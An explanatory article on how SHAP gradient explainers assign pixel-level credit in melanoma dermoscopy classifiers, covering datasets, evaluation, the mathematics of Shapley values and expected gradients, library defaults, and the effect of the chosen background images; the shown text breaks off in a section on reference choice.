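# SHAP gradient explainers for melanoma classifiers: how image regions are given credit for a prediction, and what that credit can and cannot show

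## What does a melanoma classifier do, and what is an attribution map?

A SHAP gradient explainer divides the credit for a neural network's prediction among the pixels of an image. For a network that scores photographs of skin lesions for melanoma, it gives each pixel in a photograph a number, which is positive if the pixel raised the melanoma score and negative if it lowered it, relative to a set of comparison images. Laid over the photograph, the numbers form a coloured map. SHAP is a family of methods, and a software library, based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Researchers compute these maps to learn what a network's prediction is based on.

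### Melanoma, moles and dermoscopy

Melanoma is a cancer of the melanocytes, the cells that make the skin's pigment, and it is the skin cancer most likely to kill. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* (Pınar, Yağın and colleagues, 2026) cites about 332,000 new cases and 59,000 deaths worldwide in 2022. Early detection matters because, by the same paper's figures, five-year survival drops from above 99% for localised disease to 35.6% once the cancer has spread to distant organs. A nevus, the ordinary mole, is a benign growth of the same cells. Some early melanomas are small, lack the typical signs or look just like nevi, but a doctor who cuts out everything doubtful will remove many harmless moles. A pathologist makes the final diagnosis by examining the removed tissue under a microscope.

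Dermoscopy is the inspection or photography of skin through a magnifying lens, with lighting that suppresses surface glare so that structures below the surface become visible. One of these structures, the pigment network, is a grid of brown lines around paler holes. Globules are round, brown to black clumps of pigment, and streaks are dark lines that radiate from the lesion's edge (pseudopods are streaks with a knob at the end). A blue-white veil is a structureless blue patch under a whitish haze. No single structure settles the diagnosis, since moles (nevi) also have networks and globules, though usually more regular ones. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, describe a systematic review of 40 studies and 22,796 lesions in which pseudopods and shiny white structures were highly specific to melanoma, while irregular pigmentation and blue-white veil detected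 more melanomas but also caused more false alarms.

Several checklists turn these observations into a score, and the best known is the ABCD rule. For the naked eye, the warning signs are asymmetry, a ragged border, several colours and a large diameter. The dermoscopic version keeps the first three letters and uses D for differential structures, such as the network and globules. Readers' experience matters as much as the checklist. Pham and colleagues report a 2025 meta-analysis of 100 studies in which experienced dermatologists using dermoscopy caught 85.7% of melanomas and correctly ruled out melanoma in 81.3% of the other lesions. Primary care physicians caught 49.5% of melanomas and correctly ruled it out in 91.3% of the other lesions.

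### The photographs

Most public research on melanoma classifiers uses the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which also runs yearly challenges on subsets of the archive. The archive held 13,786 dermoscopic images in February 2018. The classifier *MelanomaNet* (2025) uses the ISIC 2019 set, which alone has 25,331 images.

Many studies use HAM10000, one part of the archive. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, gathered 10,015 images spanning 20 years from the Medical University of Vienna and Rosendahl's skin cancer practice in Queensland. The images show 7,470 different lesions, because doctors photographed some lesions more than once. Nevi account for 6,705 images and melanomas for 1,113. The rest show five other diagnoses, mostly benign keratoses and basal cell carcinomas.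 Pathologists confirmed 53.3% of the cases. The other labels rest on follow-up that showed no change, agreement between two experts, or a microscopic scan of the living skin.

Some features of this collection matter for any map computed on it. The lesion usually sits in the middle of the frame. Tschandl and colleagues removed images with obstructing gel bubbles but deliberately kept those with hairs, which are common in practice. The source of an image is also a clue to its diagnosis. MoleMax HD, a camera system that the Vienna clinic used to follow high-risk patients, supplied 3,954 of the images, of which 3,720 show nevi and 24 show melanomas. In the clinic's other digital series, which came mostly from a different camera, 680 of 3,363 images show melanoma. Tschandl and colleagues cropped the MoleMax images to a standard size and corrected visible colour casts, but a network that could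 still detect traces of the camera could make a good guess at the diagnosis without using the lesion.

### From pixels to a probability

A classifier of this kind is a function. Its input $x$ is the image as a list of numbers, three colour values per pixel, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size, amounts to 150,528 numbers. Its output is one raw score per diagnosis, the logit $z_k$. A fixed formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

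$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A hypothetical network with three classes might give logits of 2 for melanoma, 1 for nevus and 0 for keratosis, which correspond to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a change in the image raises the nevus logit to 3 and leaves the other two the same, the melanoma probability falls to 0.26 although the melanoma logit has not changed. A map that explains the logit can therefore differ from a map that explains the probability, even for the same image and network, so a published map is hard to interpret unless its makers state which one they explained.

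A classifier computes its output from an image using millions of adjustable weights. The six networks that Pınar and colleagues tested had between 7.0 million and 85.8 million. Training usually starts from a network that has already learned to sort everyday photographs. An algorithm then runs through the skin images, compares the network's probabilities with the known diagnoses, and adjusts the weights to make the right diagnosis more probable. The network gets only images and labels, without the ABCD rule, so it can use any feature that separates the labels in the training images, such as a ragged border, a shade of blue or a difference between cameras.

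### How good the classifiers are

Published accuracies on HAM10000 are often 93–96%. To check how well such results hold up under strict testing, Pınar and colleagues trained six networks of different design with the same image size and the same starting photographs. They put all images of a given lesion in either the training data or the test data. Many earlier studies split by image instead, so images of the same lesion could appear in both sets, which inflates accuracy by one to three percentage points.

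Plain accuracy is misleading here because a program that answers "nevus" every time is right on 66.9% of the images. Pınar and colleagues therefore relied on balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers within each diagnosis, averaged over the seven diagnoses. The same program scores 0.143 on this measure. Their networks scored 0.664 to 0.700, and the differences between them were no larger than chance variation from one test split to the next. The most common serious error was classifying a melanoma as a nevus, the mistake clinicians fear. This happened with 16 to 21% of melanomas, depending on the network. An earlier draft of the study had reported a plain accuracy of 0.918, which the team withdrew. The best plain accuracy under the new protocol was 0.770.

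They then ran the six networks, unchanged, on 15,172 images from a hospital in Barcelona. Balanced accuracy fell by 25 points on average, to between 0.401 and 0.476. The networks still ranked lesions fairly well. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, fell from between 0.93 and 0.95 to between 0.80 and 0.84. The problem was mainly that the cut-off between diagnoses did not carry over to a population where nevi made up 35% of the images instead of 67%. Pham and colleagues note a similar fall for the best entry in the 2019 ISIC challenge, from 82.0% on familiar images to 58.8% on a set closer to clinical variety.

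These are modest networks by 2026 standards. PanDerm, a model pretrained on more than two million skin images, might do better under the same protocol, and Pınar and colleagues call testing it the most interesting next step. A classifier that makes many errors can still be useful if they are mostly false alarms rather than missed melanomas. In PROVE-AI, a prospective study of 603 lesions, the algorithm detected 96.8% of the 95 melanomas at a cut-off chosen for high sensitivity, but it also flagged roughly six in ten of the other lesions.

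An attribution map explains the score that the network produced, whether or not that score is right. When a network labels a melanoma as a nevus, even a perfectly faithful map explains a mistake, and it may look no different from the map of a correct answer.

### Attribution maps and the reasons for wanting them

An attribution is a number given to an input feature, here a pixel or a region, as its share of one prediction. An attribution map shows each number at the position of its pixel or region. Grad-CAM, the most widely used method, is not a SHAP method. It builds a heat map from the network's last convolutional layer, which may be a grid as coarse as 7 × 7 cells, and keeps only the positive values. Kernel SHAP switches patches of the image on and off and credits whole patches. The gradient explainer gives fine-grained positive and negative values, so its maps can mark evidence against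 melanoma as well as evidence for it. A finding about one of these methods may not hold for another.

Developers want attribution maps because they hope to catch networks that rely on a ruler or a pen mark. Clinicians want them because they are reluctant to act on a score alone. Regulation is another reason. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI in medical products for cancer diagnosis as high-risk and requires such systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*). Pınar and colleagues doubt that a heat map alone meets this requirement.

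Papers often make stronger claims for attribution maps. *A Deep Learning Approach for Automated Skin Lesion Diagnosis with Explainable AI* (2026) says Grad-CAM lets clinicians verify that predictions rest on clinically relevant features and not on spurious correlations, and *MelanomaNet* makes a similar claim about lesion features and artefacts. Pham and colleagues accept that a map may reveal a network's reliance on an artefact but deny that it can prove the network had a clinically valid reason for its result. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review from July 2026, likewise says that good explanations should match borders, pigment networks and colour variation but do not prove that a model is reliable. The disagreement is over whether a map can confirm that a classifier works properly as well as expose a fault. A map with its strongest values on a ruler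 is a reason for alarm, but one with its strongest values on the lesion is compatible with many ways of using the lesion, some of them useless.

### How researchers use the maps

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Paccotacya-Yanque, Bissoto and Avila, 2024) compares seven explanation methods on one classifier and gives the fullest count of how such methods are used in dermoscopy. It covers 42 studies from January 2020 to December 2023 that applied explanation methods to neural networks for dermoscopic images. Of these, 32 used pixel attribution. In 23, the use was superficial. Eighteen showed maps only as a quick check that the network focuses on the lesion, and five built the maps into the system without analysing them further. Only 9 of the 42 studies measured the quality of the explanations numerically.

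Studies usually scored a heat map by how much its highlighted pixels overlapped an outline of the lesion. This is a weak test when nearly every lesion sits in the middle of the image. In the study by Pınar and colleagues, a fixed circle in the centre of the image scored higher than three heat-map methods.

An older review, *Explainable artificial intelligence in skin cancer recognition* (2022), had similar findings. Of its 37 studies, 19 simply applied an existing method to their classifier, and 3 tested how explanations affected the performance and confidence of human readers. Newer reviews cover broader fields, so they update these findings only roughly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Cancer Classification in Medical Imaging* (Ghauth and Kustiawan, 2026) covers 46 studies published up to February 2026, 7 of them on skin. Grad-CAM appeared in 34 and SHAP in 10. The review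 excluded studies that did not evaluate their explanations, yet 27 of those included used visual inspection and 5 used purely quantitative measures. Fotopoulos and colleagues reviewed 371 radiology studies published up to the end of 2024, excluding dermoscopy. Of the 193 that validated their explanations, 10 relied on quantitative metrics. The habit of judging maps by eye seems to have continued after 2023, and it is not confined to dermatology.

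### Three claims that a map might support

Suppose a network gives a lesion a melanoma probability of 0.9, and the attribution map is strongly positive over a bluish patch near the lesion's lower edge. An author who prints this map could mean three different things by it.

The most modest claim is that the score depends on the pixels in that patch. One can check this by altering the patch and running the network again. But a patch can only raise a score relative to something else that might have been there, so the claim must specify what the patch is compared with.

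A stronger claim is that the network responds to a particular feature, the blue-white veil. But the patch is also darker than its surroundings and close to the border, and it may have a hair running across it. The map assigns numbers to positions, so it does not separate these properties. Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues criticize pixel attribution in general for marking the relevant parts of an image without indicating what the network does with them. Separating the effect of the veil from that of darkness requires changing one while holding the other fixed, or using other evidence from outside the map.

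The boldest claim is that the network weighs the veil together with the lesion's other features much as a dermatologist would. A network could use the veil without doing this, for instance by giving it the same weight in every lesion regardless of the other features. It could also match dermatologists' diagnoses by reasoning differently. Pham and colleagues cite an analysis of melanomas that doctors found by photographing suspicious moles repeatedly over time. Of these melanomas, 59.2% had none of the conventional signs and could be recognized only by comparing earlier and later images side by side. A classifier that receives a single image cannot make that comparison, however closely its attribution map follows the lesion.

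## How does the SHAP gradient explainer compute a value for each pixel?

The SHAP gradient explainer blends the photograph of a lesion with comparison photographs and measures how strongly the classifier's score reacts to each pixel in the blends. It estimates a quantity called expected gradients, which combines an averaging rule from game theory with a technique from calculus. Each part of the formula addresses a failure of a simpler method.

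### The Shapley value

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a payoff that a group of players earns together. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each receives the amount the payoff rises when they join. That amount depends on who has already joined, so a player's Shapley value is its average over every possible joining order.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, illustrate the rule with three men whose profit depends on the best score any of them gets in a quiz. They answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so the profit is $5. If the first man joins before the second, he adds $5 and the second adds nothing. If the second joins first, he adds $4 and the first man adds $1. On average over all orders, the first man adds $3, the second $2 and the third nothing. When Lundberg and Lee presented the story to 52 people, the answers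 agreed much better with the Shapley values than with the values from rival methods.

For a classifier, the players are the $n$ input numbers and the payoff is the score. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of input $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs. The bracket is what input $i$ adds to the set $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

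The sum has one term for every subset of the other inputs. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, so each Shapley value needs $2^{150{,}527}$ terms, a number with 45,314 digits. Averaging over a random sample of orders of adding the inputs avoids this sum, but even a single order requires running the network once for every input. In *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) found that one order took 696 seconds on a graphics card for ResNet50, a common image classifier with 25.6 million weights. A usable estimate needs many orders.

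### What SHAP adds

The formula leaves open what it means for a pixel to be absent, since a network cannot process a photograph with holes in it. Lundberg and Lee defined the score of an incomplete image as an average:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's score, $x$ is the image being explained and $z$ is a random image that agrees with $x$ on the pixels in $S$. If $S$ contains every pixel except those in a bluish patch, $v(S)$ is the average melanoma score over all photographs that match this one outside the patch. SHAP values are the Shapley values for this definition of $v$.

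Lundberg and Lee also proved that, among explanations that assign each feature a number and add the numbers up, only the Shapley values satisfy all three of the following conditions. The numbers must add up to the prediction, and an absent feature must get zero. The third condition is that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, the feature's number must not fall. The theorem takes the definition of absence as given, so it can't be used to choose one.

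Nobody can compute the conditional average for skin photographs, because that requires knowing every plausible way to complete the picture and how likely each one is. Lundberg and Lee therefore suggest treating the features as independent, so absent pixels can be filled in from other images, whether or not they fit. The gradient explainer departs further from the definition by changing all the pixels gradually and together, instead of switching them on or off.

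### Why the gradient at the image is not enough

The gradient of the score is the list of its partial derivatives, one per input. Each derivative is the rate at which the score would change if that input alone changed slightly. One backward pass through a neural network computes all 150,528 derivatives, so gradient methods need far less computation than the Shapley formula.

The obvious shortcut is to read importance directly off the gradient at the photograph. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this fails with a network that has one input:

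$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(u) = \max(0,u)$$

This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the shortcut gives the input no credit, although moving this input, the only one, from 0 to 2 raised the score from 0 to 1.

Large classifiers have the same problem, known as saturation. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) tracked the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, as the input changed gradually from a reference image to a picture. The output for the correct class rose early and then barely changed. A melanoma classifier that already gives a very high score because of a blue-white veil might give almost the same score if the veil were slightly bluer, so the gradient there would be close to zero.

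### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solved this by adding up the gradients along the whole way from a reference image $r$ to the explained image $x$. The points on the straight line between them are $r + \alpha(x-r)$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. The integrated gradient of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,r) = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(r+\alpha(x-r)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

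In the one-input example, with $r=0$ and $x=2$, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by $x-r=2$ gives 1, the full change in the score.

This agreement is no accident. By the chain rule, the rate at which the score changes along the line is the sum over all inputs of $(x_i - r_i)$ times the partial derivative. Integrating a rate of change gives the total change, so

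$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x,r) = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} f\bigl(r+\alpha(x-r)\bigr)\,d\alpha = f(x)-f(r)$$

This is the sum rule for a single reference image. Sundararajan and colleagues call it completeness.

The method also guarantees that an input the network does not use gets zero, and that two networks that give the same output for every image get the same attributions, however different their internal wiring. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method with such properties, but later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since given four sets of conditions that do single it out within a class of attribution methods. All of these guarantees concern how the method divides up a change in the score, and they hold whether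 the classifier relies on a ruler or on the pigment network.

In practice a program replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the sum rule and using more points if the attributions do not add up to roughly $f(x)-f(r)$.

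Because of the factor $(x_i - r_i)$, a pixel's attribution is zero when it has the same value in the input and reference images. With a black reference image, black pixels therefore get no credit, even when they belong to the lesion.

### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replaced the single reference with many. Expected gradients are the average of the integrated gradients over reference images from a distribution $D$, usually the training images:

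$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\bigl[\mathrm{IG}_i(x,r)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D,\;\alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-r_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(r+\alpha(x-r)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The second form is the useful one. It turns the integral into another average, over a position $\alpha$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One random reference and one random position give one draw, and averaging many draws approximates the whole expression. The sum rule now compares the image with the average over references:

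$$\sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\bigl[f(r)\bigr]$$

Erion and colleagues wanted a quantity they could compute quickly enough to use during training, where they penalised networks for undesirable attributions, such as very different values for neighbouring pixels. A single draw per image at each training step was enough for this, because the errors averaged out over thousands of steps. A map of one lesion needs many draws, because there are no later steps to average out its errors.

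In one comparison, expected gradients scored higher than integrated gradients on 17 of 18 benchmark measures, mostly by a few per cent. The data were synthetic, with 900 training examples per model, so this is weak evidence about photographs.

### A worked example

A toy classifier takes two pixels and outputs the score $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$. The image being explained is $(0.8,\,0.6)$, so its score is 0.48. The background set contains two reference images, $(0,0)$ with score 0 and $(0.4,\,0.2)$ with score 0.08. The partial derivative of the score is $x_2$ for the first pixel and $x_1$ for the second.

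On the line from $(0,0)$, $x_2$ averages 0.3 and $x_1$ averages 0.4, so the first pixel gets $0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24$ and the second gets $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. On the line from $(0.4,\,0.2)$, $x_2$ averages 0.4 and $x_1$ averages 0.6. Both pixels differ from this reference by 0.4, so the first gets $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ and the second gets $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$.

| Reference image | Its score | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum |
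|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| (0.4, 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The expected gradients are 0.20 and 0.24. Their sum, 0.44, equals the image's score of 0.48 minus the mean reference score of 0.04.

If $(0,0)$ were the only reference image, the two pixels would get equal credit. The first pixel gets less because the second reference image has half of that pixel's brightness.

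### What the library computes

The library does not calculate the averages exactly. A Chinese-language blog post, *SHAP源码之GradientExplainer*, reproduces its code for the TensorFlow framework, which repeats the following steps for each image:

1. Pick a reference image at random from the background set.
2. Pick one random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the same for all pixels.
3. Form the blend $\alpha x + (1-\alpha) r$, which looks like a double exposure of the two photographs.
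4. Compute the gradient of the chosen score at the blend.
5. Multiply the gradient by $x - r$, input by input.

The attribution map is the average of the products. According to the SHAP documentation, the library takes 200 draws by default and runs them through the network in batches of 50. The map has one value for each colour channel of each pixel, and people usually add the three to get one number per pixel.

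Suppose a single draw in the toy example combines the reference $(0.4,\,0.2)$ with $\alpha = 0.25$. The blend is $(0.5,\,0.3)$, and the gradient there is $(0.3,\,0.5)$. Multiplying each component by 0.4, the difference between the input and the reference, gives 0.12 and 0.20. These differ from the exact values of 0.20 and 0.24, but the average of many draws converges to them.

The running time depends on the number of draws and hardly at all on the size of the background set, because each draw uses one reference image. A run with 200 draws therefore uses at most 200 images from a background set of 1,000.

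By default, the library returns one map per diagnosis, but a user can set `ranked_outputs=1` to get only the map for the highest-scoring diagnosis. For the melanomas that Pınar and colleagues' networks labelled as nevi, that would be a map of the nevus score, where positive values are evidence for a mole.

### Sampling error

Because the draws are random, two runs on the same photograph give slightly different maps. In the toy example, single draws for the first pixel have a standard deviation of 0.11 around the true value of 0.20, so the average of 200 draws has a standard error of $0.11/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.008. Halving that error takes four times as many draws.

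The sum rule holds exactly only in the limit of infinitely many draws. With 200 draws, the sum of the two toy attributions has an expected value of 0.44 and a standard error of 0.015. The article on attribution baselines reports that, in a real network, expected gradients needed more samples than integrated gradients to get close to the correct sum, because they sample over reference images as well as positions on the line.

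A gap between the sum of the map's values and $f(x)$ minus the mean background score is therefore a sign that the run used too few samples. A small gap is less informative because errors of +0.01 at one pixel and −0.01 at its neighbour cancel in the sum but remain in the map. To check individual pixels, one can repeat the run with a different random seed and compare the maps, or set the library's option to return variances. Fixing the seed makes a map reproducible but does not make it more accurate.

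Some of the speckle in these maps would remain even without sampling error. Schut and colleagues computed integrated gradients with 256 evenly spaced points and reported strongly positive and negative values side by side, even in image regions of nearly constant colour. Each of their maps used a single reference. Averaging over references may reduce the speckle, but drawing more samples cannot remove any that is present in the exact values.

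Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, offers nearly the same method under the name GradientShap. Like SHAP, it draws a random reference and a random position and multiplies the gradient by the difference. But it uses only 5 draws by default, which gives the first toy pixel a standard error of 0.05, a quarter of its value. A map made with Captum's default settings therefore has more than six times the sampling error of one made with SHAP's. Captum can also return a convergence delta, the difference between the sum of the attributions and the change in score. It computes one delta for each draw, and a single delta may be large even when the averaged attributions are accurate, so the mean of the deltas is more useful.

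### Smoothing noise and hidden layers

Both libraries can add random noise to the explained image before each draw, but leave it off by default. The idea comes from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. SHAP's tutorial *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)* uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. According to the tutorial, noise can give smoother maps that better capture correlated regions of an image. The right amount of noise depends on how the software scales the pixel values.

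Adding noise also changes which score the map explains. The SHAP code uses the noisy copy both in the blend and in the difference from the reference, so the attributions add up to the average score of the noisy copies minus the average background score. If the noise hides fine streaks at a lesion's edge and lowers the melanoma score, the map explains that lower score, not the clean photograph's score.

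The explainer can also assign credit to the units of a hidden layer instead of the pixels. The SHAP tutorial does this for an early layer of VGG16, an older image classifier, on the grounds that a layer closer to the output is easier to explain than the pixels. Each position in such a layer depends on a patch of the photograph, so a map of the layer's credit is coarser than a pixel map. Laying that map over the photograph assumes that each unit mainly reflects the patch beneath it.

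The sum rule may not hold when the explainer is applied to a hidden layer. In the TensorFlow example in the Chinese blog post, the user first converts the images to the layer's values, and the explainer then draws its straight lines between those values, so the rule holds. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* describes a layer version that blends the photographs instead, takes the gradient with respect to the layer, and multiplies it by the difference between the layer's values for the two original photographs. The layer's values do not generally change at a constant rate as the photographs blend, so the products need not add up to the change in the score.

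### How close is the result to a Shapley value?

The SHAP documentation describes the explainer's output as estimated SHAP values, but the same page describes integrated gradients as "a bit different" from SHAP values. In some cases, expected gradients equal SHAP values. For a linear score $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, the gradient is constant, so the expected gradient of input $i$ is $w_i$ times the difference between $x_i$ and its average in the background set. Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula for SHAP values of a linear model with independent inputs. For the toy score $x_1x_2$, switching the two pixels from reference to image values in both orders and averaging each pixel's effect on the score also gives 0.20 and 0.24.

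Squaring one factor is enough to separate them. Let $f = x_1x_2^2$, with reference $(0,0)$ and image $(1,1)$. The line between them consists of the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$, where the partial derivatives are $\alpha^2$ and $2\alpha^2$. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The Shapley value averages what each input adds over the two orders in which the inputs can join. The first input to join adds nothing, because the other is still 0, which keeps the product at 0. The second adds 1, so each input's average is 1/2.

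Both answers add up to 1. The Shapley value uses only the four corner points, where each input is 0 or 1 and $x_2^2$ is the same as $x_2$. The gradient method uses the points between the corners, where the score is twice as sensitive to $x_2$ as to $x_1$. Sundararajan and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the score is the smaller of two inputs, the reference is $(0,0)$ and the image is $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients give the first input all the credit, since it is the smaller one all along the line, while the Shapley value is 1/2 for each. The researchers call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

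Schut and colleagues measured the gap between integrated gradients and Shapley values in a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. They approximated the Shapley values for 40 images, using 10,000 random pixel orders per image. They then measured each attribution map's distance from those values, on a scale where an identical map scores 0 and a blank map scores 1. Integrated gradients, estimated from random positions on the line between the baseline and the image, stayed above 1.1 regardless of the number of samples. When the researchers instead changed the pixels in eight or more random groups, one group after another, the distance fell close to zero. This hybrid method is much faster than full Shapley sampling, though each sample with eight groups takes about ten times as long as one gradient draw.

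Schut and colleagues used one reference image, so their numbers do not measure the SHAP gradient explainer. Averaging over many references may narrow the gap, but every term in the average is an integrated-gradients map, and the formula does not guarantee that the gap closes. According to the Captum documentation, its version approximates SHAP values if the features are independent and the explanation model is linear. Neither condition is realistic for photographs of skin, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and the classifier is far from linear. It is safer to call the output expected gradients, which are guaranteed to satisfy the sum rule, than to call it the Shapley value of a pixel.

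### Explaining a logit or a probability

The function $f$ can be the melanoma logit $z_m$ or the melanoma probability $p_m$. The gradient of the probability follows from the softmax formula:

$$\frac{\partial p_m}{\partial x_i} = p_m\left(\frac{\partial z_m}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The sum over $k$ covers all diagnoses, including melanoma, so the probability map combines the evidence on all of them. For example, a regular brown network that raises only the nevus logit gets no credit on the melanoma logit map and negative credit on the melanoma probability map. A pixel that raises all seven logits equally gets credit on the logit map but none on the probability map.

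Attributions for a probability are in units that are easy to understand. If the image has a melanoma probability of 0.9 and the background set averages 0.1, the attributions add up to 0.8. The probabilities of all the diagnoses add up to 1, so each pixel's attributions across the diagnoses add up to zero. This makes it clear which diagnoses gain at the expense of others.

The drawback of explaining the probability is saturation, meaning that its gradient is close to zero wherever $p_m$ is close to 0 or 1. If the probability jumps from near 0 to near 1 within a twentieth of the line, only about 10 of 200 draws land where the gradient is large, and the map depends mostly on those few. Logits have no upper limit and usually change more evenly, so their maps tend to need fewer draws.

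A third option is to explain the difference $z_m - z_n$ between the melanoma and nevus logits, which equals the logarithm of $p_m/p_n$. This suits the question clinicians most often face, whether a lesion is a melanoma or a mole. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so subtracting the nevus logit map from the melanoma logit map gives the map for $z_m - z_n$, provided both maps use the same random draws or enough draws to make sampling noise small.

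Published studies differ in which classifier output they explain. Sundararajan and colleagues and Schut and colleagues explained probabilities. In Lundberg and Lee's test on handwritten digits, Kernel SHAP explained the network's final output, while DeepLIFT explained a normalised version of the layer before the softmax. Part of any difference between the two methods' maps could come from that choice.

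### The other SHAP explainers

The SHAP library has several explainers that can process images. They differ in which features they assign values to, how they represent missing features, and how much computation they need.

| Explainer | What gets a value | How it represents absence | Cost for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient explainer | Each colour value of each pixel, or each unit of a hidden layer | Blends with randomly drawn reference images | 200 gradients by default |
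| DeepExplainer | The same | Comparison with each image in the background set | Grows in proportion to the background set |
| Kernel SHAP | Patches that the user defines | Replacement of whole patches | Often thousands of network runs |
| PartitionExplainer | Rectangles of varying size | Blurring or filling in of rectangles | As many network runs as the user allows |

Kernel SHAP needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works when the network's internals are inaccessible. It switches patches on and off in many random patterns, records the scores, and fits a linear model with one coefficient per patch. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients are Shapley values if a pattern with $s$ of $M$ patches switched on has the weight

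$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

With four patches, patterns with one or three patches on each have a weight of 0.25 and patterns with two each have 0.125, so nearly empty and nearly complete images count most. For the related sampling explainer, SHAP's default is twice the number of features plus 2,048 network runs, which is 2,148 for 50 patches. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for a tiny image of a digit. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) added a way to detect when the estimate has settled, uncertainty estimates, and a technique for reducing the variance.

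DeepExplainer builds on DeepLIFT, which also works backwards through the network. At each unit, it replaces the gradient with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, relative to a reference. In the saturated example above, that ratio is 1/2 between $x=0$ and $x=2$, while the gradient at the image is 0. The original version used the average input as its only reference. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) corrected this by using a whole background distribution. According to SHAP's documentation, 100 background images give a good estimate of the average output and 1,000 give a very good one. The values add up to the same difference as those of the gradient explainer. However, the ratios do not obey the chain rule, so the result can depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks with identical outputs for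 every input and showed that DeepLIFT gave them different attributions.

PartitionExplainer, like Kernel SHAP, needs no gradients. It repeatedly halves the image, hides and reveals the pieces, and divides each rectangle's credit between its two parts. The resulting values are Owen values, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. If the network can be run only a few times, the method stops at large rectangles. More runs let it divide the image further where the score changes most.

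For a melanoma image, patch methods may give a ruler or a whole lesion a single value with moderate computation, whereas the gradient explainer gives a fine-grained map that the user can add up over any region afterwards. These sums can differ from the patch values even without sampling error. For example, if two patches of a lesion affected the score like $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the function $x_1x_2^2$, Kernel SHAP would credit them with 1/2 each and the gradient explainer with 1/3 and 2/3.

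## How does the choice of background images change the map?

The gradient explainer credits a pixel with how much the score rose or fell because the photograph has that pixel value instead of the values in the background images. Changing the background set therefore changes the map, even when the photograph and the classifier stay the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sum up the choice of reference in the question "Compared to what?" A lesion can be compared with a black square, bare skin or 200 other lesions, and the credit given to a pixel may differ in both sign and size between the resulting maps.

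### One dark pixel under two references

On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, a pixel in a dark lesion might have a brightness of 0.2 and the skin around it 0.8. Take a toy classifier with a single pixel as input and the melanoma score $f(x) = 1 - x$, so that darker pixels score higher. Its gradient is −1 everywhere, and the attribution is

$$(x - r)\times(-1) = r - x$$

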